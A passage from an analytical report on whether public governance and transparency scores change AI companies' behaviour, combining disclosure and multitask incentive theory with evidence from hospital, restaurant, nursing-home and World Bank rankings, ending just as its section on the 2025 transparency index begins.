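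Readers must also know that the silent company is withholding something. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), summarising earlier theory, notes that unravelling stops short when a company might be silent because it doesn't know the answer. A company that tested whether its model helps hackers and disliked the result looks the same as one that never ran the test. That gives companies a reason not to run it, and a duty to publish strengthens that reason. *Quality Disclosure and Certification Theory and Practice*, a review written soon after the 2008 financial crisis, gives the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish what they found.

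The review lists several other reasons why good firms may keep quiet, and some of them fit AI companies well:

- A firm with a good result this year may expect a worse one next year. If it publishes now, readers will notice when it stops.
- A figure can hurt the whole industry. All cigarette makers avoided discussing long-term harm, including those whose cigarettes were less harmful. An AI company with the lowest rate of some alarming failure might prefer that nobody discussed the rate.
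- Two competitors may both stay silent because clear comparisons would push them into a price war.
- Readers may want different things. The model has one scale on which everyone prefers more, whereas a safeguard that reassures a hospital may annoy a programmer whose requests it blocks.

Very good firms may also choose not to publish their scores because they think they have nothing to prove. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite a study in which the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings didn't display them, while those with slightly lower ratings did, to stand out from worse ones. Customers who assumed that a missing rating meant poor hygiene would have misjudged the best restaurants.

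The most important assumption for governance scores is that readers penalise silence. Suppose that disclosure in the five-firm example is free again, but three in five readers assume a silent firm is average and value it at 3, while the rest reason correctly. If firms 1 and 2 stay silent, the careful readers value them at 1.5, and the average valuation is 2.4. Firm 2 would get only 2 by disclosing, so it stays silent. Firm 3 still discloses. A majority of trusting readers protects firm 2 about as well as a disclosure cost does, and it protects firm 1 much better.

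*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game in which one player holds information and another has to act on it. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the uninformed players weren't sceptical enough when the other player disclosed nothing. How much the informed players withheld depended strongly on how they expected the other players to react, and their expectations were accurate on average.

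The players kept making mistakes when they got no repeated feedback. Professional investors may do better than players in an experiment. But feedback requires someone to reveal the truth afterwards, and readers of an AI governance score rarely find out what a silent company was hiding. An index can help by listing the same questions for every company and showing which ones it left unanswered. A reader who has never thought about whistleblower policies can still see that a company didn't answer the question about them.

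### How a reward for the score can reduce other work

The disclosure models take each firm's quality as given. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how work changes when a reward depends on only part of it. One example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression.

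In the model, an agent divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them better than others. If spending time on one task makes it harder to spend time on another, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. This happens even if the measured task is measured perfectly.

Suppose an AI company has ten units of effort, such as employees, to divide between documentation, *d*, which an index scores, and testing, *t*, which it doesn't. Before anyone publishes a score, the company's private benefit is √d + 2√t. The square roots mean each extra unit of either adds less than the one before, and the 2 means the company values testing more, perhaps because tests catch faults that would drive customers away.

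The company does best when one more unit would add the same benefit in documentation as in testing. An extra unit adds about 1/(2√d) in documentation and 1/√t in testing. These are equal when t = 4d, so the company puts 2 units into documentation and 8 into testing.

Then an index appears, and the resulting press coverage is worth another 2√d to the company. Its total benefit is now 3√d + 2√t. An extra unit of either adds the same benefit when 3/(2√d) = 1/√t, or d = 2.25t, which gives about 6.9 units of documentation and 3.1 of testing. Documentation has more than tripled, which raises the company's score without any lying, while testing has fallen by over 60%.

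Goodhart's law, which EleutherAI applied to the transparency index, can also take effect this way. Before publication, documentation is a good indicator of testing among companies like this one, because a company with twice the staff does twice as much of both. After publication, a company that cares about its press coverage has 6.9 units of documentation and 3.1 of testing. An otherwise identical company that ignores the press still has 2 units of documentation and 8 of testing. The company with more documentation now does less testing, so a reader who trusts the score picks the wrong company.

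The bad result depends on the fixed budget. The table shows what happens if the company can instead buy as much effort as it likes at 0.5 per unit, and what happens if each kind of work also makes the other more useful.

| Assumption | Documentation and testing before publication | Documentation and testing after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ten units of effort in total | 2 and 8 | 6.9 and 3.1 |
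| Unlimited effort at 0.5 per unit | 1 and 4 | 9 and 4 |
| Unlimited effort at 0.5 per unit, plus an extra benefit of ½√(d × t) | 7.1 and 11.1 | 28.4 and 21.8 |

When the company can hire freely, the reward leads it to add documentation without changing how much testing it does. When documentation and testing support each other, both increase. Such support is plausible for some tasks, such as writing an incident plan. Someone has to find out who is allowed to switch the chatbot off, and the team can then rehearse the written plan. It is much less plausible for a glossy annual report.

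Real companies probably fall between these cases. They can hire, but experienced safety staff are scarce and get more expensive as a company hires more of them. Testing would then fall, but by less than under a fixed budget. A deadline moves a company closer to the fixed-budget case, because it can't hire and train a tester in the few weeks before a survey closes.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered a homeowner who can measure a builder's punctuality but not the builder's care or helpfulness. They concluded that if the job is worth nothing without care, the best contract pays a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality. By analogy, if the unscored part of AI governance is essential, publishing no score could be better than publishing a partial one.

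That conclusion assumes that the builder would take some care without a bonus. A company that would do little testing anyway has little to cut. If its private benefit from testing were ½√t instead of 2√t, it would begin with only 2 units of testing and end with 0.3. The case against partial scores is strongest for companies that already do a lot of good work out of public view, and may matter little for the rest. The model also lets the employer choose the size of the bonus, whereas the publisher of an index can't control how much journalists or investors care.

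The obvious remedy is to score the neglected work too. Where that is impossible, Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis favours giving easily measured tasks to one person and hard-to-measure tasks to another. An AI company could, for example, have someone other than its testers write its answers to indexes. It could still move money from the testers to the people who write the answers, but it would have to do so openly.

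### Five ways to game a score

A company that moves staff into documentation does at least produce documentation. It may have cheaper ways to raise its score.

A company can write to the rubric, producing text that meets each criterion without changing what anyone does. Detailed criteria help companies that only want the points as much as those that want to improve, so a scorer can't easily remove the temptation to game the score without also removing useful guidance. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a crude case from Greenville, South Carolina, where in 1989 a teacher gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Indicators are safer when a company can meet them only by actually doing what they measure, such as publishing the code for a test.

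Letter grades give companies a reason to stop improving at a grade boundary. On the AI Safety Index, a company that reaches 2.7 gets a B-, and its letter won't change again until it reaches 3.0. The Future of Life Institute reduces this problem by also publishing the decimal scores. But exact scores can discourage participation. *Coarse Grades* shows that broad grades can attract mediocre participants, who benefit from sharing a grade with better ones, and that the information gained from their participation can outweigh the precision lost.

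The five firms illustrate the trade-off. Suppose the disclosure cost stays at 0.7, but the scorer gives firms 2 and 3 the same grade. If both take part, readers value each of them at 2.5, which leaves 1.8 after the cost. Firm 2 now prefers to take part, since it got only 1.5 by staying silent with firm 1. Readers can no longer tell firm 2 from firm 3, but they can now tell firm 1 from firm 2. If readers are so trusting that they value a silent firm at more than 1.8, though, firm 2 still stays silent.

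A company can also choose the scope of the assessment. It might document its best-known model thoroughly and leave out older models or those only its staff use. In a self-assessment, it can pick its most organised department. The score may be accurate for what it covers, but the company will present it in a press release as a score for the whole company. A scorer can prevent this by choosing what to assess, provided the company gives it access.

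When a score measures whether companies keep their promises, a company can raise it by promising less. A company that kept seven of its ten promises scores 70%, and it can reach 100% by deleting the other three. Fines for breaking one's own safety framework, like those in California, give a company the same motive. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks already use phrases such as "may consider" for major actions like pausing development. Some frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, so companies could all lower their standards together without breaking their own rules. Scoring how ambitious the promises are, as well as whether they are kept, would remove much of the benefit of promising less.

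The fifth method is pressure on the scorer. A company is most tempted to use it when it pays for its own rating or buys other services from the rater. The review of disclosure theory mentions Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after questions arose about its auditing and consulting for the energy company Enron. A scorer that takes no money may still depend on companies to answer its questions, and a company can hint that it won't answer next year. Pressure is hard to distinguish from a fair complaint, because companies sometimes find real mistakes in their scores. Publishing the objections and the scorer's replies would let outsiders judge whether the objections were fair.

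### Transparency-washing

A company can use disclosure to deflect scrutiny, a practice called transparency-washing, even when every statement is true and the score is accurate. Zalnieriute (2021), in *"Transparency-Washing" in the Digital Age*, describes a corporate focus on small procedural matters that distracts from substantive obligations and is unlikely to change the political or legal situation. An AI company might answer fifty questions about its documentation while lobbying against a law that would let a regulator stop a release, hoping the answers will persuade legislators that the industry is already open enough.

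The order of information matters too. *Manipulation By Mislaid Priorities* gives the example of a food package that highlights the whole-grain flour and leaves the white flour unmentioned or hard to find. It argues that this emphasis harms even rational buyers who know what the seller is doing. In Milgrom's more optimistic model, if buyers can absorb only a few facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and buyers infer that the rest are no better than the worst fact they heard. But in practice a reader has to spend time looking for the fact that matters, and may give up.

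An independent index can limit this, because the scorer decides what to ask and what to put first. But an index can also make this easier. The first transparency index reported that a company could score 82 by copying practices that at least one competitor already followed. Stelling and colleagues treat their equivalent figure as encouragement, but EleutherAI thought the 82 gave companies a recipe for transparency-washing.

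Critics could call almost any partial disclosure a distraction, but to prove it they need to show that people would have asked harder questions without it. An index might equally attract scrutiny by giving journalists and legislators something specific to ask about. A useful test is whether companies cite their scores when they argue against audits or regulation, and whether officials accept the argument.

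### Whether low scores discourage candour

Publishing low scores could also make companies less honest. A company that admits to a serious incident may get a bad headline, while a competitor that said nothing about the same kind of incident avoids one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, similarly argues that without legal protection for disclosure, companies may have strong reasons to suppress risk information that would help everyone else. Participants suggested safe-harbour rules and tiered disclosure, with general findings for the public and sensitive details for trusted technical bodies.

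Whether publishing scores makes companies less candid depends on how much more harshly readers judge bad news than silence. On the transparency index, companies generally score better by admitting that a safeguard is missing than by saying nothing. A panel grading the quality of governance should mark down a missing safeguard, but it can avoid rewarding silence by treating a safeguard as missing unless the company discloses it. That is harsh on companies with good reasons for secrecy, and for them a confidential audit may work better than either approach.

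This argument is also stronger for information that outsiders can't find themselves. A company loses little by admitting that its policy names no executive, because anyone can read the policy, but it has much more to lose by reporting an incident that outsiders would never have discovered. A public index could therefore lead companies to write better policies but become more secretive about their failures.

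### Predictions that evidence can test

Almost all of these theories allow scores to rise after publication, so rising scores can't show which theory is right. The theories differ over who improves, on which indicators, and what happens to unscored work.

| If this explanation is right | We should see |
|---|---|
| Reputation | More improvement where customers or recruits use the scores, and less when an organisation sees its score privately |
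| Learning from peers | Improvement where others have published detailed examples, even at organisations under little public pressure |
| Proof of feasibility | Other organisations adopting a practice soon after one has shown that it works |
| Information for regulators | Improvement that follows legal duties or inspections more closely than publication dates |
| Silence as bad news | Readers marking down organisations that don't answer, and only the weakest staying silent |
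| Effort moving between tasks | Scored work improving while unscored work declines, especially where staff and money are fixed |
| Gaming | Scores bunching just above grade boundaries, promises getting vaguer, and no change in independent measures of outcomes |
| Transparency-washing | Organisations citing good scores to resist audits or laws, and officials accepting this |
| Loss of candour | Fewer survey answers, incident reports or risky tests after a poor public score |

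## Evidence from public grades in other sectors

Hospitals and restaurants had public grades long before AI companies did. Some places introduced these grades while similar places did not, which researchers can treat as a natural experiment. They measure how much an outcome changed where grades became public, subtract the change over the same years in places without public grades, and attribute the remainder to the grades. If the death rate fell by 3 percentage points in a state with grades and by 2 points elsewhere, the estimated effect is a fall of 1 point. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the grades. The biggest dispute in this literature is about that assumption.

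### Cardiac surgery report cards

In December 1990 New York's health department began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around a blocked heart artery. The department adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing similar figures in November 1992. Death rates among New York's bypass patients fell, and several researchers credited the published rates.

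*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested another explanation, that surgeons had begun to choose healthier patients. A state's database may record that a patient has diabetes, but the surgeon knows how severe it is. A surgeon who turns away the worst cases can therefore lower even an adjusted death rate without operating any better.

The test needed a group of patients whom hospitals couldn't choose. Most bypass operations are planned, which gives surgeons time to decline, but heart attack patients arrive as emergencies and almost always stay at the first hospital they reach. Using records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, Dranove and colleagues followed about 970,000 bypass patients and 1.77 million heart attack patients across the country from 1987 to 1994. They estimated how ill each patient had been from hospital spending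 on that patient in the previous year.

Between 1990 and 1994, that earlier spending fell by 7% among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania but hardly changed in other states. Among heart attack patients, it rose by similar amounts in both groups of states, so older people with heart disease in New York and Pennsylvania had not become healthier. With controls for differences between hospitals and states, the report cards were associated with a 3.7% to 5.3% fall in how ill bypass patients were.

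Healthier heart attack patients, those who had not been in hospital the year before, became more likely to get a bypass but gained little from it. Sicker patients were no more likely to get a bypass than before, and they got fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor widens the artery with a balloon. Readmissions for heart failure fell by 0.2 percentage points among the healthier patients but rose by about 2 points among the sicker ones, a large increase when the rate for all heart attack patients was about 9%. Deaths among sicker patients also rose in one version of the analysis but not in the other.

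Dranove and colleagues then repeated the analysis on bypass patients alone, as earlier researchers had done, and deaths within a year appeared to fall by about 1 percentage point. Someone who looked only at the published measure would have called the policy a success, but the wider group of patients it was supposed to help did worse.

The report cards also did some good. Teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues used as a rough stand-in for good hospitals, began to treat a larger share of the most severely ill patients. This is a good result if sick patients have the most to gain from a skilled surgeon. Other researchers cited in the paper found that some poorly rated hospitals changed how they cared for patients and that highly rated ones gained market share.

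One reason for caution about the overall verdict is that only two states published these report cards, so anything else that changed in both could distort the estimate. The main findings survived when the team compared the two states only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, and when it allowed for a separate trend in the two states, but the rise in hospital spending became statistically insignificant. Another reason is that the data cover at most the first four years. Over a longer period, weak surgeons might have given up the operation and others might have improved. However, a survey that the paper cites supports the finding on selection. In it, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass.

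Much of the harm may have come from what the states chose to grade. New York and Pennsylvania graded an operation, which a surgeon can refuse to perform. California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness, which count every patient who arrives with it. Dranove and colleagues found no robust sign of patient selection in those two states, and heart failure among their heart attack patients fell by 0.6 percentage points relative to other states. This is only weak evidence, because those report cards used cruder data and Dranove and colleagues did not expect them to have much effect. Still, it supports scoring every model that an AI company runs, because a company that picks which models are scored can be selective, as a surgeon can with patients.

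Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), a blog post comparing this study with a later one by Chen and Meinecke, concludes that report cards improve quality only when the public can see them, and that patient selection appears under the same condition. If so, keeping scores private would prevent some gaming but also most of the improvement.

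### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Restaurant grading is a more favourable case for publication, because inspectors visit the kitchen and customers see the grade before sitting down. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. A month later the county voted to put inspection results in restaurant windows, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. A score of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants below 70 got a card showing their numerical score.

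Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), combined every inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998 with confidential tax records showing the revenue of 13,544 restaurants. Some cities in the county made grade display compulsory before others, so the study could compare compulsory with voluntary display. Scores rose by 4.4 points on average where display was compulsory. They also rose by 3.25 points where it was voluntary, perhaps because owners expected it to become compulsory.

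Customers also responded to the grades. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene score had no detectable effect on its revenue. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7% for restaurants with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by 1% for those with a C. This is unusually direct evidence for the reputation mechanism because it shows that buyers acted on a grade and that owners had money at stake.

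Scores can also rise because inspectors become more lenient. Before 1998 the distribution of restaurant scores was smooth, but once a 90 earned an A, a sharp spike appeared at exactly 90. Some owners may have stopped cleaning once they were sure of an A, but Jin and Leslie thought it more plausible that inspectors were overlooking a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. Either way, one would expect gaming to produce this bunching at a grade boundary. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group that studies disclosure rules, reports grade inflation in San Diego as well, and significant inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

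To test whether kitchens had really become cleaner, Jin and Leslie counted hospital admissions for illnesses that people mostly catch from food, an outcome that restaurant inspectors do not record. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California between 1995 and 1999, and used admissions for other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, as a second comparison. They estimated that compulsory grade cards had cut admissions for food-related illness by about 20%.

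That figure became influential. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world had since adopted restaurant grading. In 61% of the debates they identified, officials or commentators had cited the illness finding. The general case for disclosure also relied on it. Weil, Fung and Graham argue that disclosure works when it becomes part of everyday decisions, and they used Los Angeles as their model of such a policy.

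### The 2019 re-analysis

Ho and colleagues wanted to use hospital admissions to judge a grading system they were designing for Seattle. They calculated that admissions varied so much by chance that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect, and they wondered why Los Angeles had been so different. They collected hospital records from 1983 to 2009 and illness reports that California requires doctors and laboratories to file.

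The longer record includes one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which peaked in Southern California around 1994, just before Jin and Leslie's data begin. A major cause appears to have been contamination at a single large egg ranch. Egg producers introduced testing and vaccination, and the illness receded over the next five years. Northern California had no such outbreak, so in a comparison of Los Angeles with the rest of the state, the end of the outbreak looked like an effect of the grade cards.

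Neighbouring Orange County never graded its restaurants, yet its reported salmonella rate fell at least as fast.

| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1994 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County (grade cards from January 1998) | 25.2 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Orange County (no grade cards) | 24.8 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test. They applied the original model to Southern California without Los Angeles, as if those counties had adopted grade cards in 1998. None had, but the model still produced an effect of about the same size. The model assumed that food-related illness and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but one was falling and the other rising. When Ho and colleagues corrected this and compared Los Angeles with its Southern California neighbours, the estimated effect of grade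 cards disappeared.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions had still declined relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the decline was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene across the region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and that illness had been falling there since 1994. A benefit that spread from Los Angeles should have appeared in Los Angeles first. Inspecting the county's more than 20,000 restaurants took months, but the supposed effect appeared everywhere in the first quarter of 1998.

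The critics' explanation is more convincing because it accounts for the timing, while the other requires a local rule on displaying grades in restaurant windows to have had an immediate effect in San Diego, 120 miles away. The critics estimate that compulsory display had zero effect between 1995 and 1999, but their margin of error runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%, so a modest health benefit remains possible. Their re-analysis did not dispute the findings on scores and revenue, so the evidence that customers and restaurants respond to grades still stands.

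Later cases support that narrower conclusion. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that 35% more restaurants earned an A in the three years after grading began than in the three years before. In San Francisco, according to *Digitizing Disclosure*, putting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp cut customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. An alert shown only for the worst restaurants cut it by a further 9%, and restaurants that had received one became less likely to get a second. The same information had more effect when customers saw it as a warning while choosing a restaurant, and a twice-yearly report on AI companies can't easily reproduce that.

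Voluntary posting is weaker than mandatory posting. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that when Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants decide whether to post their grades online, only 58% of later inspections led to a posted grade. Worse restaurants were generally less likely to post, as disclosure theory predicts, but among restaurants with an A, the better ones posted less often.

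### Waiting times in English hospitals

In 2000 the English government began to combine public grades for hospitals with targets, rewards and penalties, a policy critics called "targets and terror". Patients in the National Health Service (NHS) had sometimes waited more than 18 months for planned surgery. The government set a maximum wait of 18 months by March 2001 and reduced it in steps to six months by the end of 2005. It published each hospital's performance and gave every hospital zero to three stars a year, based on waiting times and other measures. Managers of poorly performing hospitals could lose their jobs, while those of successful hospitals got more freedom and could keep certain surpluses.

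Scotland had the same health system as England until 1999, when its new government took charge of health policy. It kept its existing 12-month limit on waits until 2003, which was at first stricter than England's, but it published no waiting times for individual hospitals and threatened nobody's job. *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) compared the two countries from 1997 to 2004. Relative to Scotland, the proportion of people on English lists who had waited more than six months fell by around 20%, and the proportion who had waited more than a year fell by closer to 60%. England did better whether the comparison used published or unpublished Scottish figures, though the size of the difference varied. Wales and Northern Ireland, which also avoided the English policy, did worse than England too.

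Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, examined whether hospitals had shortened the waits by neglecting other care. The average wait of treated patients had fallen by 13 days, and the longest waits had fallen much more. Hospitals treated more planned patients, emergency care did not decline, and some measures of the quality of care improved. The researchers found no evidence that hospitals had moved patients up the list merely because a deadline was near.

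They did find that hospitals had manipulated the lists. The target covered only an "active" list of patients ready for treatment. A hospital could suspend a patient who was supposedly unfit or unavailable, so that those days didn't count, or remove the patient from the list altogether. Both happened more often under the policy, although the researchers saw no sign that it had harmed patients' health.

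*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) gives worse examples. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of the services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under the limit. Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours of arrival, so some left patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were ready for the four hours to begin. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

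These findings are compatible because a national average can improve while particular hospitals do serious damage, and delayed eye appointments would probably not show up in figures on emergency admissions or lengths of stay. The eye clinic is the clearest case in this literature of effort moving from unmeasured to measured work, but the statistical evidence suggests that such cases did not cancel out the gains in planned care. This is consistent with Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, since an organisation that can expand or has slack need not take effort away from other work.

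English hospitals had room to expand. The NHS budget grew quickly in these years, probably faster than Scotland's, and The King's Fund's *Strategies to reduce waiting times for elective care* associates the shorter waits with both a bigger supply of care and changes in how the system worked. Propper and colleagues tried to allow for resources in their 2007 study. They could not separate the effect of publication from that of the threat of dismissal, because England introduced both together, and they describe their result as the effect of a closely monitored policy with sanctions. Their result is therefore little evidence of what a published grade can do on its own.

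The improvement did not last by itself either. The eleven waiting-time targets in the English NHS's constitution were still public in June 2024, but the NHS was missing nine of them, according to the Nuffield Trust's *Improving access to treatment* (2024).

### Nursing homes that report on themselves

In December 2008, Medicare's administrators began to give every nursing home in the United States between one and five stars, based in large part on data the homes supplied. The rating had three components. Government inspectors provided the first by visiting the home. The home reported the other two, which were its staffing levels and a set of quality measures such as how many residents had fallen or developed bedsores.

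The formula gave those reports a lot of influence. It started from the inspectors' stars, then added a star for high staffing and another for excellent quality measures. A home that inspectors rated average, at three stars, could therefore present itself to families as a five-star home based on data it had reported itself.

*Winning at All Costs* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2018) found that profits at California nursing homes rose with star ratings, which gave owners a reason to inflate their reports. It compared homes' self-reported scores with inspectors' findings and estimated that 6% to 8.5% of homes were likely inflators. Nobody audited the suspected homes, so this estimate is an inference from statistical patterns and may include honest homes that happened to do badly in an inspection.

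Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020) used a more direct check. When a resident breaks a hip in a fall, the nursing home is supposed to report it, and the hospital bills Medicare for the treatment. The researchers found about 150,000 serious falls in hospital bills from 2011 to 2015 and looked for each one in the homes' reports. The homes had reported only 57.5%. Some omissions were surely due to carelessness, but they would still mislead a family comparing two homes, because the home that kept better records would look more dangerous.

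Medicare's administrators eventually replaced nursing homes' self-reported staffing figures with payroll records, which are harder to fake because they match what a home pays its workers. In July 2018 Kaiser Health News reported that seven in ten homes had lower staffing under the new method, with an average decrease of 12%.

Families may not have used the ratings much anyway. Ho and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Werner and others, which found that an earlier nursing home report card led patients to choose better-rated homes, but the effect was minimal. Families often have to find a bed near home within days, and may have only one or two to choose from.

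### The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

In all these cases the graded organisations had a motive to cheat. In the World Bank's *Doing Business* reports, the publisher's own managers altered the results. From 2003 the Bank, which lends to and advises governments, scored countries on how easy their rules made it to start and run a company, and the last edition ranked 190 economies. Governments cared a great deal about their rank, and India's made reaching the top 50 a national goal.

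In June 2020, people inside the World Bank reported irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions of its Doing Business ranking. The Bank suspended the ranking that August and reviewed the data. In December, it announced that staff had improperly changed the data for four countries.

| Country and edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | 62 | 63 |
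| United Arab Emirates, 2020 | 16 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan, 2020 | 34 | 28 |

The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who was responsible, and published the firm's report in September 2021. China had complained about its ranking while the Bank was asking its member governments, including China's, for more capital. According to WilmerHale, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, pressed the team to find ways to raise China's score. Staff then changed China's data on starting a business, legal rights and paying taxes, and the country kept the 78th place it had held the year before. Georgieva, who by then led the International Monetary Fund, denied the account, and the Fund's board kept her in the job after its own review.

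The Saudi change raised the country only one place in the overall ranking, but it also affected a separate list of the countries that had improved most. WilmerHale found that a manager had told staff to keep Jordan off the top of that list, and that the staff added points to Saudi Arabia's score until it came first. Saudi Arabia was also paying the Bank for advice on reform. Azerbaijan's changes lowered its rank by six places.

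The World Bank ended *Doing Business* on the day it released the report. It had published its methods in detail, and outsiders had criticised them for years, but they couldn't see scores change between the draft and the final version. The alterations became known because staff reported them. An AI index that publishes evidence for every mark, as SaferAI does, would make such tampering easier to spot than one that publishes only an average of confidential grades. The Future of Life Institute doesn't lend money to AI companies or sell them advice, so it doesn't have the World Bank's particular conflict of interest.

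### Which of these conditions hold for AI governance

The next table compares the five cases on the conditions that seem to have mattered most.

| Case | Could outsiders observe the outcome? | Did the graded organisation supply the data? | Did users have alternatives? | What improved | What people gamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac surgery report cards | Yes, deaths and readmissions | Partly, through clinical records | Often, since most operations were planned | Matching of sick patients to teaching hospitals | Choice of patients |
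| Los Angeles restaurant grades | Only roughly, since few cases of illness can be traced to a restaurant | No, inspectors did | Yes, many and nearby | Inspection scores; effect on illness unproven | Scores near the A boundary |
| English hospital targets | Yes, waiting times | Yes, with some outside checks | Few | Long waits, under threat of dismissal | Waiting lists, ambulance times, unmeasured appointments |
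| US nursing home stars | Partly, through inspections and hospital bills | Yes, for two of three components | Few, and little time to choose | Reported scores; effect on care uncertain | Staffing figures and reports of falls |
| *Doing Business* | Partly, since outsiders could read the laws but not easily see practice | Partly, through local experts and officials | Investors did | Some business rules | Scores, by the publisher's own staff |

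Most of these studies relied on large numbers of recorded outcomes, which AI governance lacks. Researchers caught surgeons gaming their grades because Medicare recorded what happened to 1.77 million heart attack patients, and caught nursing homes because hospitals billed for 150,000 falls. The outcomes that worry AI safety researchers most, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon, are so rare that a company with very poor governance may go years without one. Even in Los Angeles County, which has about 400 hospital admissions a year for food-related illness, chance variation and contaminated eggs from one ranch misled careful economists for 16 years. Nine AI companies will not produce enough disasters for a similar test.

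Outsiders can more easily count ordinary failures, such as service outages, leaked account details and successful attempts to get a chatbot past its safeguards. These counts could be used to check AI governance scores, much as hospital bills can be used to check hospital grades, provided that someone other than the company collects them. They would provide little evidence of how the company prepares for much worse events.

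Most of the evidence in AI governance scores also comes from the companies, in policies, model documentation and survey answers, so the scores are more like nursing home stars than restaurant grades. Scorers can read a company's safety framework, which is better than relying on a nursing home's own report of its staffing, but they can't inspect the company's practices as a restaurant inspector inspects a kitchen. Payroll records were useful for correcting the nursing homes' figures because they existed for another purpose and were hard to fake. AI scorers might look for similar records, such as invoices from outside testers or logs of the computing power that safety teams used, but companies would have to agree to share them.

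Customers of AI companies can switch chatbots more easily than a family can move a frail parent to another nursing home, and the restaurant evidence suggests that a visible grade could affect their choices. But while diners can avoid the risk of a dirty restaurant by eating at a clean one, a hospital that buys from the best-governed AI supplier is still exposed to whatever the worst-governed one releases. Customers therefore have less reason to pay for good AI governance than for clean kitchens, and the people with the most at stake may not be customers.

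England's combination of publication and sanctions is also mostly missing for AI, where no publisher of an index can dismiss an executive. The English results are the strongest evidence here that a public measure can change what an organisation does, but managers in England could lose their jobs over bad numbers.

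## How AI companies changed under repeated scoring

Nobody can dismiss an AI executive over a bad grade, so published scores have to influence AI companies through weaker pressures. Two indexes have scored several of the same companies at least three times. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has had three editions since October 2023, with average scores of 37, 58 and about 41. The AI Safety Index has had four editions since late 2024, and the leading company's score has barely changed over the last three.

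Much of the quick rise and later sharp fall in the average transparency scores came from changes in how the researchers gathered evidence and which companies they scored.

### The rise in 2024

The second edition came out in May 2024, seven months after the first. It used the same 100 indicators and the same standard for each point, so the 21-point rise in the average score can't have come from a change in the questions. The main change was that companies now wrote their own reports. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) counted 233 pieces of information that the 14 developers had not made public before, an average of 16.6 each. Some were too vague to earn a point, but together they raised the average score by 14.2 points.

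Without them the average would have been about 44. The other 7 points of the rise must have other causes. Some companies were new, the reports could point to public documents that the researchers had missed in 2023, and a few companies may have published more between the two editions.

Outsiders learned new facts from the reports. Writer disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. AI21 Labs published its first model card, a public document describing a model, for Jurassic-2. OpenAI added only that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because it was inaccurate, and its score rose by one point. These disclosures don't show that the companies changed how they worked.

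Eight developers appear in both the 2023 and 2024 editions, and they gained 19 points on average. That average includes a 32-point gain for Hugging Face and its partners, but their two scores were for models from different research collaborations. The researchers asked the same questions both times but scored only three developers on the same model, so those three give the cleanest comparison. AI21 Labs, a small company, gained 50 points, while two large companies, Meta and OpenAI, gained 6 and 1.

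Companies also tended to answer the easier questions. Twelve of the fourteen developers described their model's risks, but only five had evaluated unintentional harms and only four deliberate misuse. The share of points earned for information about computing power rose from 17% to 51%, while the share for giving outsiders access to training data fell from 20% to 7%. Bommasani and colleagues attribute that fall to legal risk, since a company that opens its training data may reveal copyrighted or private material.

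### The fall in 2025

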